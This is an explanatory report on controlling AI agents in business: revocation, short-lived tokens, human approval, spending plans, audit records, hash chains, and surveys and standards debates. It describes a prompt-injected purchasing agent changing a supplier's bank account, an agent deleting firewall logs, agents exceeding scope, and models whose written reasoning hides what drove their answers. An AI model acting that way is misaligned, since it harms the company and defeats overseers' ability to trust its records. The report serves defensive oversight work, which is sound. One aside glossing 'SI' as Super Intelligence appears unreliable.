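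A supplier that receives a security event still has to act on it. The supplier may not support CAEP, or may support only some of its events. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance, but a product doesn't have to support all three. The manufacturer should therefore test with each supplier that a revoked session really ends.

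### Waiting for the token to expire

Short-lived tokens have a similar effect without any message. The table shows how long an agent making five calls a second could keep working after the decision to stop it, assuming a signal takes two seconds to arrive and take effect.

| Arrangement | Longest delay after the decision | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, no signal | 3,600 seconds | 18,000 |
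| Five-minute token, no signal | 300 seconds | 1,500 |
| One-hour token, signal arrives | 2 seconds | 10 |
| One-hour token, signal gets lost | 3,600 seconds | 18,000 |
| Five-minute token, signal gets lost | 300 seconds | 1,500 |

Expiry is slower but more dependable, because it needs no connection to the supplier, which only has to check the date. It also requires issuing more tokens. A company with 500 agents would issue 500 tokens an hour if each lasted an hour, and 6,000 if each lasted five minutes. If the authorisation server failed, agents with five-minute tokens would soon stop working.

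It makes sense to use both a revocation signal, for speed, and a short token lifetime, in case the signal fails. Neither helps if the authorisation server keeps renewing the agent's token, so the decision to stop the agent has to reach that server too. If the agent has delegated work to other agents, the company also has to find which of their permissions depend on the one it has withdrawn.

Stopping an agent does not undo its earlier actions, even if the stop works perfectly. OpenAI offers developers a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the review runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the service finds a problem, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. For some types of request, the service can send an alert but doesn't stop anything automatically.

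Stopping the model also does not necessarily stop the agent, because the program around the model may still have ten orders in a queue when the model's output ends. OpenAI tells developers to stop sending actions when they receive the error, and not to retry the blocked work automatically. A program that treated the error as a network fault and tried again could restart the work that was meant to stop.

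### Asking a person first

Human approval comes before the action, so a correct refusal prevents it completely. The approver may also know something that no policy records. The purchasing manager, for example, may know that the factory is about to close a production line and doesn't need 200 bearings. An approver can also phone the supplier before deciding, and is responsible for the decision. OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions even when they use its monitoring, because the monitoring can miss problems.

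People can't approve actions as fast as an agent takes them. Even if only 1% of an agent's calls needed approval, an agent making five calls a second would produce 180 requests an hour, or one every 20 seconds. A manager who spent 30 seconds on each would need an hour and a half for every hour of the agent's work. The manager can let the agent wait or spend less time on each request. The second is easier, especially once the manager has approved a hundred harmless requests and expects the next one to be harmless too.

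People behave this way with other software. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The important measure is how often people approve harmful requests, which an overall approval rate doesn't show.

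Anthropic had reported a month earlier that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is reasonable for code on a laptop, where a developer can usually restore the old version. With orders and payments, it brings back the delay between a mistake and someone noticing it, which prior approval was supposed to remove.

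A person who approves actions one at a time can also miss the purpose they serve together. OpenAI argues that monitoring single actions no longer reveals the aim of the whole run when models work alone for hours, days or weeks. A manager might approve a search for new suppliers, then a new supplier record, then a small test order, and only later realise that the agent has replaced the usual supplier.

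### Approving a plan with limits

The manager could instead approve a plan once, before the work begins:

```text
Part:      6204 bearing
Supplier:  S-17
Quantity:  up to 240
Price:     up to 20 euros each
Orders:    at most 2
Ends:      Friday, 18:00
```

The gateway then enforces these limits, and the agent can check prices and place orders, spending at most 4,800 euros. The manager makes one decision that deserves a few minutes' attention, and the agent asks again only if it needs something outside the plan. Progent likewise requires approval only for policy updates that expand the agent's permissions.

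Blackburn and colleagues use the same arrangement for payments. An agent acts alone within limits that an authorised person has granted. A person must approve, with a biometric check, any new payee, changed destination, higher amount or irreversible payment method. The approval applies to a hash of the exact payment, including the recipient and the amount, so it becomes invalid if any detail of the payment changes afterwards. They describe the design in detail but give no measurements of how well people use it.

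The hash also addresses a problem with what approvers see. Blackburn and colleagues mention companies where two people approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the company later sends to the bank. An agent makes this worse if it writes the summary the manager reads, because a manipulated agent might describe a new bank account as "updated contact details". The approval screen should take the supplier, account number and amount directly from the request and show the old values beside the new ones.

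Plans have to be narrow enough to exclude harmful actions. A plan to "update the supplier records" would have allowed the fraudulent bank account in the clerk's task. Plans also fail when circumstances change, for example when the supplier has only 150 bearings. If the manager is asleep and nobody else answers the request for a change, the safe default is to refuse it, but the factory may then run short. The company can reduce this problem by naming a second approver or including an alternative supplier in the original plan.

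### Legitimate bursts and single harmful actions

A quota based on normal work will sometimes block unusual but legitimate work. For the year-end inventory, the purchasing agent might need 2,000 stock lookups in ten minutes. With a quota of 100 calls an hour, these would take 20 hours. If the company permanently raised the quota to 2,000 calls an hour, the agent could also make that many unwanted calls on any other day. A better option is to raise the limit only for stock lookups, and only until the inventory ends.

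A quota that refills gradually handles short bursts better. The agent might have 100 calls available at once and regain one every ten seconds. In any period of *t* seconds, it could then make at most:

100 + *t* / 10 calls

This allows 130 calls in five minutes but 8,740 in a day. An attacker who can wait would get much more than the five-minute figure suggests, so the company also needs a daily limit. An attacker can also use up the quota deliberately. An email that tricks the agent into repeating a useless search gives the attacker no data, but it can prevent the agent from ordering bearings for the rest of the day.

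The exposure formula counts every action equally, although one action can do more harm than a thousand others. Changing a supplier's bank account or deleting a database takes only one call, so no quota above zero would prevent it. For such actions, the company has to withhold the permission or require approval each time.

It can also delay the effect of some actions. In the bank-details fraud, the manufacturer paid the invoice two weeks after the agent changed the account. The finance system could have held the new account number for five days and notified the supplier through an address already on file before the email arrived. A detection time of four days is too long to stop an agent making five calls a second, but with this hold it would have been short enough to save the 4,000 euros.

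## Accounting: what an agent's audit trail must record

Two weeks after the purchasing agent changed the supplier's bank account, investigators have little but records to explain how it happened. Engineers first designed network accounting for more ordinary purposes. *Introduction to Accounting Management* (Aboba, Arkko and Harrington, 2000) defined it as collecting data on resource use to plan capacity, allocate costs, bill customers and carry out audits.

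These uses need records of different quality. A company planning capacity can lose some records or keep only a sample, as long as the sample isn't biased. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee could in theory bill without any usage records, while one that charges by the minute loses revenue with every lost record. An auditor needs to know definitely what happened in order to compare it with what should have happened.

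The access server produced a Start record and a Stop record for a dial-in session, and could also produce interim records with the totals so far. If the server crashed before it sent the Stop record, the last interim record preserved most of the data. When a price changed during a session, the server could write a separate record for each price and link the records by the session identifier.

An agent's audit trail must support attribution (who acted, and on whose authority) and reconstruction (what the agent had read, what it did and which rule allowed it). Totals were enough for nemo's bill, because a 40-minute call cost the same whatever nemo typed. But a total of three calls by the purchasing agent doesn't show whether all three were stock checks or one changed a bank account. Ibrahim and Li argue that nobody can prevent all misuse by agents, because agents find new tools and other agents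 while they work. They therefore require a faithful record of authorisation events, available during and after the work.

### The agent's call under the manager's name

Suppose the agent places an order through the purchasing manager's own login session. The finance system might write this line:

```text
09:14:07  manager@manufacturer.example  order.create  S-17  4000 EUR  allowed
```

The line would be identical if the manager had typed the order. If the manager later denies placing it, the company can't tell from this log whether the manager forgot, the agent made a mistake or a thief used the session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that systems often log agents' calls this way.

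A delegated token identifies the user and, in its `act` field, the agent, so the policy enforcement point can log both. South also wants the log to identify the agent instance, since many copies may run under one identity.

Systems further along may still fail to record the agent's identity. An older finance system may accept only an API key, so South suggests a gateway that exchanges the agent's token for the key. The finance system then logs the key, and only the gateway's log connects the call to the agent. An agent that clicks through a website in the manager's browser bypasses such controls. Even a unique identifier may not be traceable to an accountable person or organisation. South criticises a method MCP has relied on for this reason, because it lets any program register itself and receive an identifier without such a link.

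### A record of one purchase order

A fuller record of the same order might look like this:

```json
{
  "record": 48211,
  "time": "2026-12-04T09:14:07Z",
  "trace_id": "7c3e91d04ab25f68e1709bd2546fa83c",
  "user": "manager@manufacturer.example",
  "agent": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/agent",
  "instance": "run-7730",
  "delegation": [
    {
      "from": "manager@manufacturer.example",
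      "to": "spiffe://manufacturer.example/purchasing/agent",
      "grant": "G-204"
    }
  ],
  "task": "restock-6204",
  "tool": "order.create",
  "arguments": {
    "part": "6204", "quantity": 200,
    "supplier": "S-17", "amount_eur": 4000
  },
  "decision": { "result": "allow", "policy": "purchasing", "version": 37 },
  "result": { "status": "created", "order": "PO-10392" },
  "reported_by_agent": {
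    "model_requested": "model-5.1",
    "model_answered": "model-4.8",
    "configuration": "sha256:9c1e...",
    "sources": [
      { "id": "email-5512", "hash": "sha256:41ab...", "trusted": false },
      { "id": "stock-6204", "hash": "sha256:d07f...", "trusted": true }
    ]
  }
}
```

If the manager's request had passed through a second agent, `delegation` would have another entry. An auditor needs the policy version to find the rules that applied at the time of the order, since an administrator may have changed them. The record has two model fields because a provider can send a request to a different model from the one the company chose, as Anthropic's safeguards did with most requests in the coding test of Fable 5.1. The configuration hash covers the agent's instructions and list of tools.

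The `sources` field lists the documents that were in the model's context when it made this call. Each has a hash, so an investigator can check that the stored copy matches what the agent read. In the bank-details fraud, this field would lead the investigator to the thief's email.

The enforcement point in front of the finance system writes most of this record. It can check the user, the agent, the arguments and the decision directly, but it can't observe which emails the model read or which model answered. The agent's program must supply those facts, and an attacker who controlled the program could falsify them, so the record lists them separately. The model writes none of the record, just as nemo wrote none of the dial-in accounting records, which came from the access server.

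The enforcement point should store the record before it forwards the order, and add the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, someone can identify the order by its missing result and check it with the finance system. Aboba and colleagues warn that if an intermediary acknowledges a record before the server has accepted it, the sender may delete the only copy. If the log is unavailable, the agent should stop placing orders, as it should when the gateway can't reach the budget server.

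### Connecting the records of one task

Restocking the bearings takes several calls, and each system keeps its own records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes several agents that jointly approve a payment in error. One plans, another retrieves information and a third carries out the action. Their fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent caused the mistake.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for connecting such records. A span is a record of one operation, with its start and end times. Spans that belong to the same job have the same trace identifier, and each one also identifies the span that started it:

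```text
restock-6204                      purchasing agent
    choose next step              model provider
    stock.query                   stock system
    choose next step              model provider
    order.create                  finance system
        check supplier            policy decision point
```

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to fields such as the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the data source, the requested model and the model that answered. These conventions have no field for the delegation chain or the policy decision, so the manufacturer would have to add its own.

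The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. A company that keeps logs for years should record which version of the conventions each entry follows, because a later version may rename the fields.

An agent and an MCP tool server produce separate traces by default, according to Langfuse, which makes tracing software. To connect them, the agent has to send its trace identifier with the tool call. A convention in the Model Context Protocol puts the identifier in the request's `_meta` field, under the name `traceparent`:

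```text
00-7c3e91d04ab25f68e1709bd2546fa83c-5b20c6f4d19e7a38-01
```

The long number identifies the trace, and the shorter one identifies the span that made the call. Sessionize's *Distributed Tracing For MCP*, a conference talk summary, dates the standard form to the MCP specification of 28 July 2026. A related field called `baggage` can carry other information, such as a conversation number or details about the user. This field goes wherever the request goes, so the manufacturer should remove anything confidential before calling an outside tool.

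Trace identifiers help people find records but don't prove who made those records, because any caller can copy or invent an identifier. Companies also commonly keep only a sample of their traces to save money, which is adequate for measuring delays but not for an audit. A company that randomly keeps 1% of its traces has a 99% chance of having discarded the one an auditor needs.

### The supplier's half of the evidence

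Once the agent sends the order to the supplier's portal, neither company has the full story.

| Fact | Manufacturer's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| Who delegated the order | Yes | Only if the token identified the manager |
| Which emails the agent had read | Yes | No |
| The order as the agent sent it | Yes | No |
| The order as it arrived | No | Yes |
| The supplier's stock and credit checks | No | Yes |

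If both companies record the manufacturer's order number and a hash of the order's contents, they can match their logs and notice if anything changed on the way. Aboba and colleagues expected each organisation to need its own copy of every record, and cautioned that the organisations can't be assumed to trust each other. If an online marketplace sits between the two, it should forward the original records rather than its own summary, and each record should be protected so that both companies can detect changes.

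A mismatch shows only that the companies disagree. Suppose the supplier delivers 2,000 bearings and its log contains an order for 2,000, while the manufacturer's log contains an order for 200. Either company could have edited its log, so an arbitrator would need stronger evidence.

### Mutual TLS and non-repudiation

Non-repudiation means having evidence that prevents a party from credibly denying an action later. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends mutual TLS for every call between agents and services "to ensure non-repudiation", but mutual TLS can't settle a dispute over whether a party took an action.

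The agent's signature covers only part of the opening exchange. The two sides encrypt and protect everything that follows, including the order, with secret keys they share, so the supplier could have produced an encrypted order for 2,000 bearings itself. If the supplier kept a full recording of the connection, it might prove to an arbitrator that the manufacturer's agent had connected, but not what the agent had ordered.

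In a signed request, the agent's signature covers the order, including the quantity. The supplier can check this signature but can't create one. If the supplier keeps the order, the signature and the agent's certificate, it can show them to the arbitrator, who can repeat the check. A signed receipt from the supplier gives the manufacturer similar evidence of what the supplier accepted.

The type of signature matters. A DPoP signature doesn't cover the content of a request, so it would leave the quantity in dispute. Some services "sign" requests with HMAC, which uses a key that both sides know, so it has the same weakness as mutual TLS.

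The agent's certificate may have been valid for only an hour, so the supplier also needs evidence of when the agent signed, such as a timestamp from an independent service. Otherwise the manufacturer could argue that a thief signed the order later with an old key. The contract or the law determines whether the manufacturer has to pay for an order that its agent signed by mistake.

The guidance's claim is more reasonable inside one organisation. The manufacturer operates the finance system and trusts its log, so an authenticated connection is enough to attribute a call to the agent. The guidance also recommends that organisations sign authorised commands, which would produce evidence for outsiders.

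### A chain of hashes

A signature protects one order but doesn't stop somebody with access to the log from deleting or altering other records. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. For each new record, the logging system calculates:

*h*(*n*) = H(*h*(*n* − 1), record *n*)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and *h*(*n* − 1) is the hash stored with the previous record. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. If an employee changes record 500 in a log of 1,000, its stored hash no longer matches. If the employee corrects that hash, the hash for record 501 no longer matches, and so on to record 1,000.

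A computer can recalculate all 501 hashes in a fraction of a second, so a chain that the employee fully controls offers little protection. The manufacturer has to send the latest hash regularly to somebody else, such as an outside auditor. If it does so every hour, the employee can secretly rewrite only the records made since the last hash was sent, though a busy agent can produce thousands in that time. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed another protection in the late 1990s, in which the logging machine changes its secret key after every entry and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine then can't forge earlier entries.

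The manufacturer may also want to prove to the supplier that one order was in its log without disclosing the other records. It can do this by arranging the hashes in a tree, where each hash above the bottom row is computed from the two below it. Proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes, since log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20.

A hash chain can't detect a record that was false from the start or an action that nobody recorded. It also can't restore deleted records. A dishonest company could keep two chains and show a different one to each auditor, unless the auditors compare hashes.

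An agent with write access to the log could therefore add false records to a valid chain. It could also delete records, as the software-update agent did when an employee asked it to clean up the firewall logs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends running agents in isolated environments without write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account can probably edit any log on the laptop, so following this recommendation means sending its records to another machine immediately.

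### Accurate records of a manipulated agent

In the bank-details fraud, every record can be accurate without any of them looking suspicious. Searching the log for refused requests or unknown agents would turn up nothing. The hypothetical procurement agent's logs looked normal for the same reason.

The list of sources narrows the search but doesn't identify the cause. If the context contained 30 emails, the record shows that the model had access to all 30, but not which one led it to change the account. Asking the model for its reasons, or reading the reasoning it wrote at the time, may not reveal the cause either. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints to the answers and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. These models are now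 old, but the experiment shows why an auditor should use written reasoning to guide an investigation and not treat it as proof of the cause.

Replaying the task gives better evidence. An investigator can run the same model on the saved context with the tools disconnected, then rerun it with one email removed at a time. Models can respond differently to the same input, so each version needs several runs. If the agent tries to change the account in 18 of 20 runs with a particular email and in none without it, the email was probably the cause. Replaying requires the full text of the context and access to the same model, which the provider may have retired.

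### Volume and personal data

An agent making five calls a second makes 432,000 calls a day. If a monitoring program wrongly flags 0.1% of normal calls, staff get 432 false alarms daily and could easily miss a real attack among them. A company may use another AI agent to sort the alarms, but the log can contain text written by an attacker, which might manipulate the second agent too.

Much of the volume is repetition, because each model call includes most of the previous context. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each adds 2 kilobytes. Saving the whole context at every step takes:

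2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100 kilobytes

Saving each addition to the context only once takes 200 kilobytes, about 50 times less, and an investigator can still rebuild the context of any step. The records then refer to stored documents by their hashes, as the purchase-order record does.

The messages sent to and from a model are often sensitive. OpenTelemetry warns that they are likely to contain personal data, and its conventions record them only if a developer enables it. This default protects privacy, but without the messages an investigator can't find a hidden instruction or replay the task. A complete log also brings together information from systems with different access rules, so someone who can read it may learn the organisation's budget without having access to the finance system.

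The manufacturer can keep the text in a separate store, with stricter access and earlier deletion, and put only hashes in the main log. Deleting an email from the store then leaves the hash chain intact. Hashing alone does not hide short values. Someone who knows that the maximum price is a whole number below 256 can find it by hashing every possibility and comparing the results with the log. The system should therefore add a secret random value to each item before hashing it.

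### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

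For most high-risk systems, the EU AI Act doesn't list the fields a log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A company could therefore comply without recording a delegation chain or using a hash chain.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the *National Law Review* reported in force from 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as some machinery and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that filters job applications would normally count as high-risk, but one that only orders bearings probably would not, so the manufacturer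 would have to decide how much of its purchasing agent's work to record.

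## Practice in organisations and the dispute over existing standards

The manufacturer must know which agents it has before it can decide what to record about them. Surveys suggest that many companies don't know which agents they have, although identity-software vendors paid for some of the best-known of these.

### What the surveys measured

*Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports that 21% of organisations keep a live register of their agents and 28% can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in every environment. Vendors often quote both figures. According to the association's press release (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), 285 IT and security professionals answered the survey online in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, financed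 the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The association's analysts interpreted the results.

On its website, Strata Identity (2026) words two of the results differently from the association.

| Result | Association's release | Strata's website |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | Can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" | Can trace them to "a human sponsor" |
| 44% | "Use or plan to use" static API keys | "Rely on" static API keys |

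Suppose the manufacturer can trace a 3 a.m. order to the stock system that triggered it, but not to any person. The manufacturer could count towards the 28% under the association's wording but not under Strata's. Similarly, a company that plans to use API keys next year doesn't rely on them yet.

The 21% figure also depends on which organisations it includes. Another 32% had a register that wasn't live, 32% planned to build one within a year, and 8% had none. Only 40% had agents in production, and 31% were still running pilots or tests. If these percentages all cover the same respondents, at most about half of the organisations with agents in production (21 out of 40) had a live register. The share would be that high only if every live register belonged to one of those organisations.

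Only 18% of respondents were highly confident that their identity systems could manage agents, and 84% doubted that they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access.

Other surveys by the same association had similar results. In January 2026 it questioned 228 IT and security professionals for Aembit, another vendor of access controls, which paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The title of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release gives the result, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* actions. According to TechIntelPro's *Cloud Security Alliance Survey*, a third survey, from April 2026, found that 82% of organisations had discovered unknown agents in the past year, while 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. If both questions went to the same people, at least half of them (82 + 68 − 100 = 50%)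 gave both answers. Some may have become confident because they had just found the unknown agents, but others were probably overconfident.

Surveys like these can show what security staff believe about their companies and which problems worry them. They are weaker evidence of what the companies do, because one person answers for a whole organisation and may not know about an agent that another department runs. Even in a random sample of 285, chance could move the 21% by about five percentage points either way, and people who volunteer for a survey on agent security may differ from those who don't. The sponsors also sell remedies for the problems in the questionnaire, which affects the choice of questions but doesn't make the answers false.

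### Whether the controls reduce incidents

In the April survey, 65% of organisations reported an incident involving an AI agent. Another survey, by the association and the agent-security vendor Zenity, found that more than half had seen an agent exceed its permitted scope, as reported in Zenity's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*. None of these figures measures how incidents changed after a company adopted a control, so they can't show whether registers, short-lived tokens or narrower permissions reduce the number of incidents or the damage from them.

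A simple comparison could give the wrong answer. A company that starts logging its agents' calls will notice incidents it used to miss, so its count may rise while its agents become safer. Companies with many agents are also more likely both to have incidents and to buy controls. A useful study would follow companies that adopted the same control at different times, detect incidents the same way throughout, and measure harmful actions per million calls and the loss from each. Progent and CapScope achieved their reductions in simulated tasks, where the researchers knew about every attack because they had planted it.

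### The Five Eyes guidance

In joint guidance published in May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions first, because a company may be able to simplify a repetitive process or drop it.

The agencies want organisations to secure agents under the security frameworks they already have, including zero trust, rather than treat agent security as a separate discipline. The reason given in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's text is that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. An appendix lists what should be in place before the first agent starts running, such as strong authentication, credentials that expire when the job is complete and a tested incident response plan.

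The advice on registers is that each agent should have its own keys, and that a trusted register should link the agent's identity to the roles it may have. The organisation should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the register. A test agent that someone forgot to register then couldn't use the finance system, whereas with an unenforced list it would keep its access until somebody noticed.

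An organisation should introduce agents in stages, starting with narrow access and expanding it only when continuing evaluations support this. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and whether they can be reversed. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to agree as well when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents may add less protection than it appears to if they all run on the same model.

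Oddly, the guidance limits agents to low-risk tasks but also explains how to approve high-stakes actions. This may be because agents are already used in critical infrastructure and defence, which the agencies acknowledge in their introduction. The agencies also expect the field to change. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

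### What companies let agents do

Many companies have gone beyond the agencies' limit. The Cloud Security Alliance's April survey found that 53% of organisations let agents work autonomously on low-risk tasks and had people review higher-risk actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran their agents fully autonomously. The 53% follow the agencies' advice on human approval but also give agents work that the agencies say agents shouldn't do yet.

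Practice differs more sharply from the agencies' guidance when an agent exceeds its scope. The agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, but only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks an out-of-scope action, while 38% require human approval and 24% require a log entry. Approval can work if requests are rare enough for people to read them, but a log entry alone does not stop the action.

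Companies can also disagree about which tasks are low-risk. The manufacturer might count stock checks as low-risk but not changes to bank accounts. The risk of one action can also depend on what another makes possible. Changing a supplier's phone number looks harmless, but in the bank-details fraud the false number would have let the thief confirm the new account.

The case for a strict limit is that, as the agencies warn, gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. The opposing argument is that employees also make mistakes in sensitive work, and a company can cap the loss from an agent's mistakes with spending limits and delays. It seems more sensible to apply the limit to each action than to the agent as a whole. The purchasing agent could then check stock and prepare orders by itself, while the finance system would require a person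 to confirm any change to a supplier's record that affects payment.

### The NIST project

The Five Eyes guidance lists what organisations should do but doesn't include a working example. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, builds example systems from commercial products and plans to provide one. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed the project on 5 February and invited comments until 2 April.

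Much of the concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists of questions, such as how a company can give an agent the least privilege it needs if nobody can predict what it will do, how the company can connect an agent's action to a person's approval, and what limits the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded. They proposed to work on these with existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. They also listed SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, which could do the same for agents' identities. When the manufacturer retired its purchasing agent, for example, one SCIM request to each system could delete the agent's account there.

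The project covers agents inside an enterprise, such as office assistants, security tools and coding agents. Its first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The purchasing agent's work in the finance system would be in scope, but an unknown shopping agent on the manufacturer's website would not.

Some vendors have published posts attributing a statistic on API keys to the concept paper, which never mentions API keys. WorkOS, which sells login and access software, more carefully presents the inadequacy of API keys as an implication of the paper's questions. NIST staff did criticise static keys directly in a separate blog post, *Back to the Future*, on 27 August.

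The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November. NIST has published several related documents since the comment period closed. On 15 September, it announced the final version of its guidelines on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026), which were still a draft when the August post recommended them. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. The centre has also released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub.

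The practical guide is still to come. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis instead of by a deadline. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence and replaces "AI" in the project's title.) In the November session notice, the demonstration was still "planned". Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government itself had no unified way to establish agents' identities across agencies, as reported in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

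### The case for building on existing standards

In *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST argue that most of the security problems of early agents are old ones. People share their passwords with agents, developers leave long-lived keys in settings files, and administrators grant more access than a task requires. Identity specialists have worked on all these problems for decades. Kasselman and colleagues take a similar position in their IETF draft.

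Their strongest argument is practical. The manufacturer can already give its agent a separate identity and short-lived tokens that work at only one service. A completely new system would help only after the manufacturer's suppliers, cloud providers and software vendors had adopted it too. Until then, attackers would keep exploiting the old weaknesses, as they did with the stolen Drift tokens.

Fisher and Galluzzo accept that agents also bring new problems and that the standards will have to evolve. They consider consumers' agents especially difficult, because a company has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to tell it apart from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is working on credentials that connect an agent to its user, but the work is at an early stage.

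A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) also attributes much of the problem to deployment. In a reply to a separate NIST request about agent security, it says organisations have implemented less detailed control than people and agents expect. If that is right, a new standard would face the same delay as the existing ones.

### A third kind of actor

Some critics object that existing identity systems recognise people and ordinary programs, and an agent is neither. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* says an agent may act for several principals within one task and pass some of their permissions to other agents. Matt Caulfield of Cisco says that interviewing people, checking their background and verifying their identity before they start a job can take months, but a company can set up an agent in minutes. He makes this comparison in VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than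 access control* (2026), an article that Cisco sponsored.

In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a procurement agent that a team launches in a hurry, using an existing service account (an account meant for a program) with broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. Bradshaw concludes that, besides a credential, an agent needs a named sponsor, a limited mandate, a declared level of autonomy and evidence that will survive an investigation.

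Defenders of the existing standards can reply that the team in this story ignored those standards. It shared an account, used long-lived credentials and granted far too much access, which would also be mistakes with an ordinary program. Fisher and Galluzzo themselves want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. A company can record a sponsor and a level of autonomy alongside that identifier without replacing OAuth or SPIFFE.

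The critics are right that somebody has to choose a sponsor for each agent and decide how much independence it should have. SPIFFE can prove which agent is calling, but those decisions are outside its scope. This seems to be a reason to add an approval process for agents, similar to the one companies have for new employees, but a fairly weak reason to change how agents authenticate.

### Reach and use

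One commenter on the August post argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. The bank-details fraud is an example. Another commenter wrote that an agent can switch tools, delegate work or find a different data source after it receives permission. Even if each step is valid, the company can lose track of whether the work still serves its original purpose. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies proposes checking each consequential action against a recognised authority and refusing the action if that authority can't be established.

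A defender of existing standards could answer that permissions can control what an agent does with its access as well as what it can access. A policy decision point that checks each order's supplier and amount is close to what Forbes proposes, and Rich Authorization Requests and AuthZEN already provide parts of it. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues also go beyond permissions. They want to track where prompts and data come from and use that information in decisions about an agent's actions.

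This reply is incomplete, because an agent can still make bad choices within a permission, however narrow. A replacement for OAuth would have the same limit unless it could determine what the purchasing manager wanted. Data-flow rules can block some of these choices, but enforcing them also requires knowing which agent is calling and for whom, so they depend on the identity standards that the critics consider inadequate.

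### Trust between organisations

The objection about trust between organisations is harder to answer. A commenter from Hushmesh, which develops its own identity technology, points out that an agent's identity is only as reliable as the organisation behind it. When the supplier accepts the purchasing agent's certificate, it also relies on the manufacturer's administrators, computers, key storage and policies, which it cannot inspect. These dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together.

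Suppose an order depends on the identity systems of four companies, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious compromise during the year. The chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

With 20 companies, it is about 18%. Hushmesh wants to use cryptographic identifiers to link agents, their actions, their authority and the people responsible, so that other organisations can verify these dependencies. In its reply to the concept paper, SpruceID (2026) proposes giving each agent's environment an identity together with its capabilities. It also wants authorisation policies to be signed documents that other systems can check independently, instead of settings scattered across individual services.

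Companies that trade with strangers already use methods that can limit this risk without removing it. The supplier can restrict which agents the manufacturer vouches for and cap the manufacturer's credit. Contracts can assign the losses, and auditors can inspect how each company protects its keys.

Stronger cryptography wouldn't remove the need for trust. A signature shows that the manufacturer approved a policy and that nobody has altered it since, but the policy may still be careless. Evidence that an agent runs unmodified software relies on trust in the maker of the security chip, and the supplier still has to decide whether that software is safe. Even so, the supplier would learn more from such evidence than it now does from a certificate. NIST's first phase is unlikely to settle the matter, because it leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

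### Who benefits

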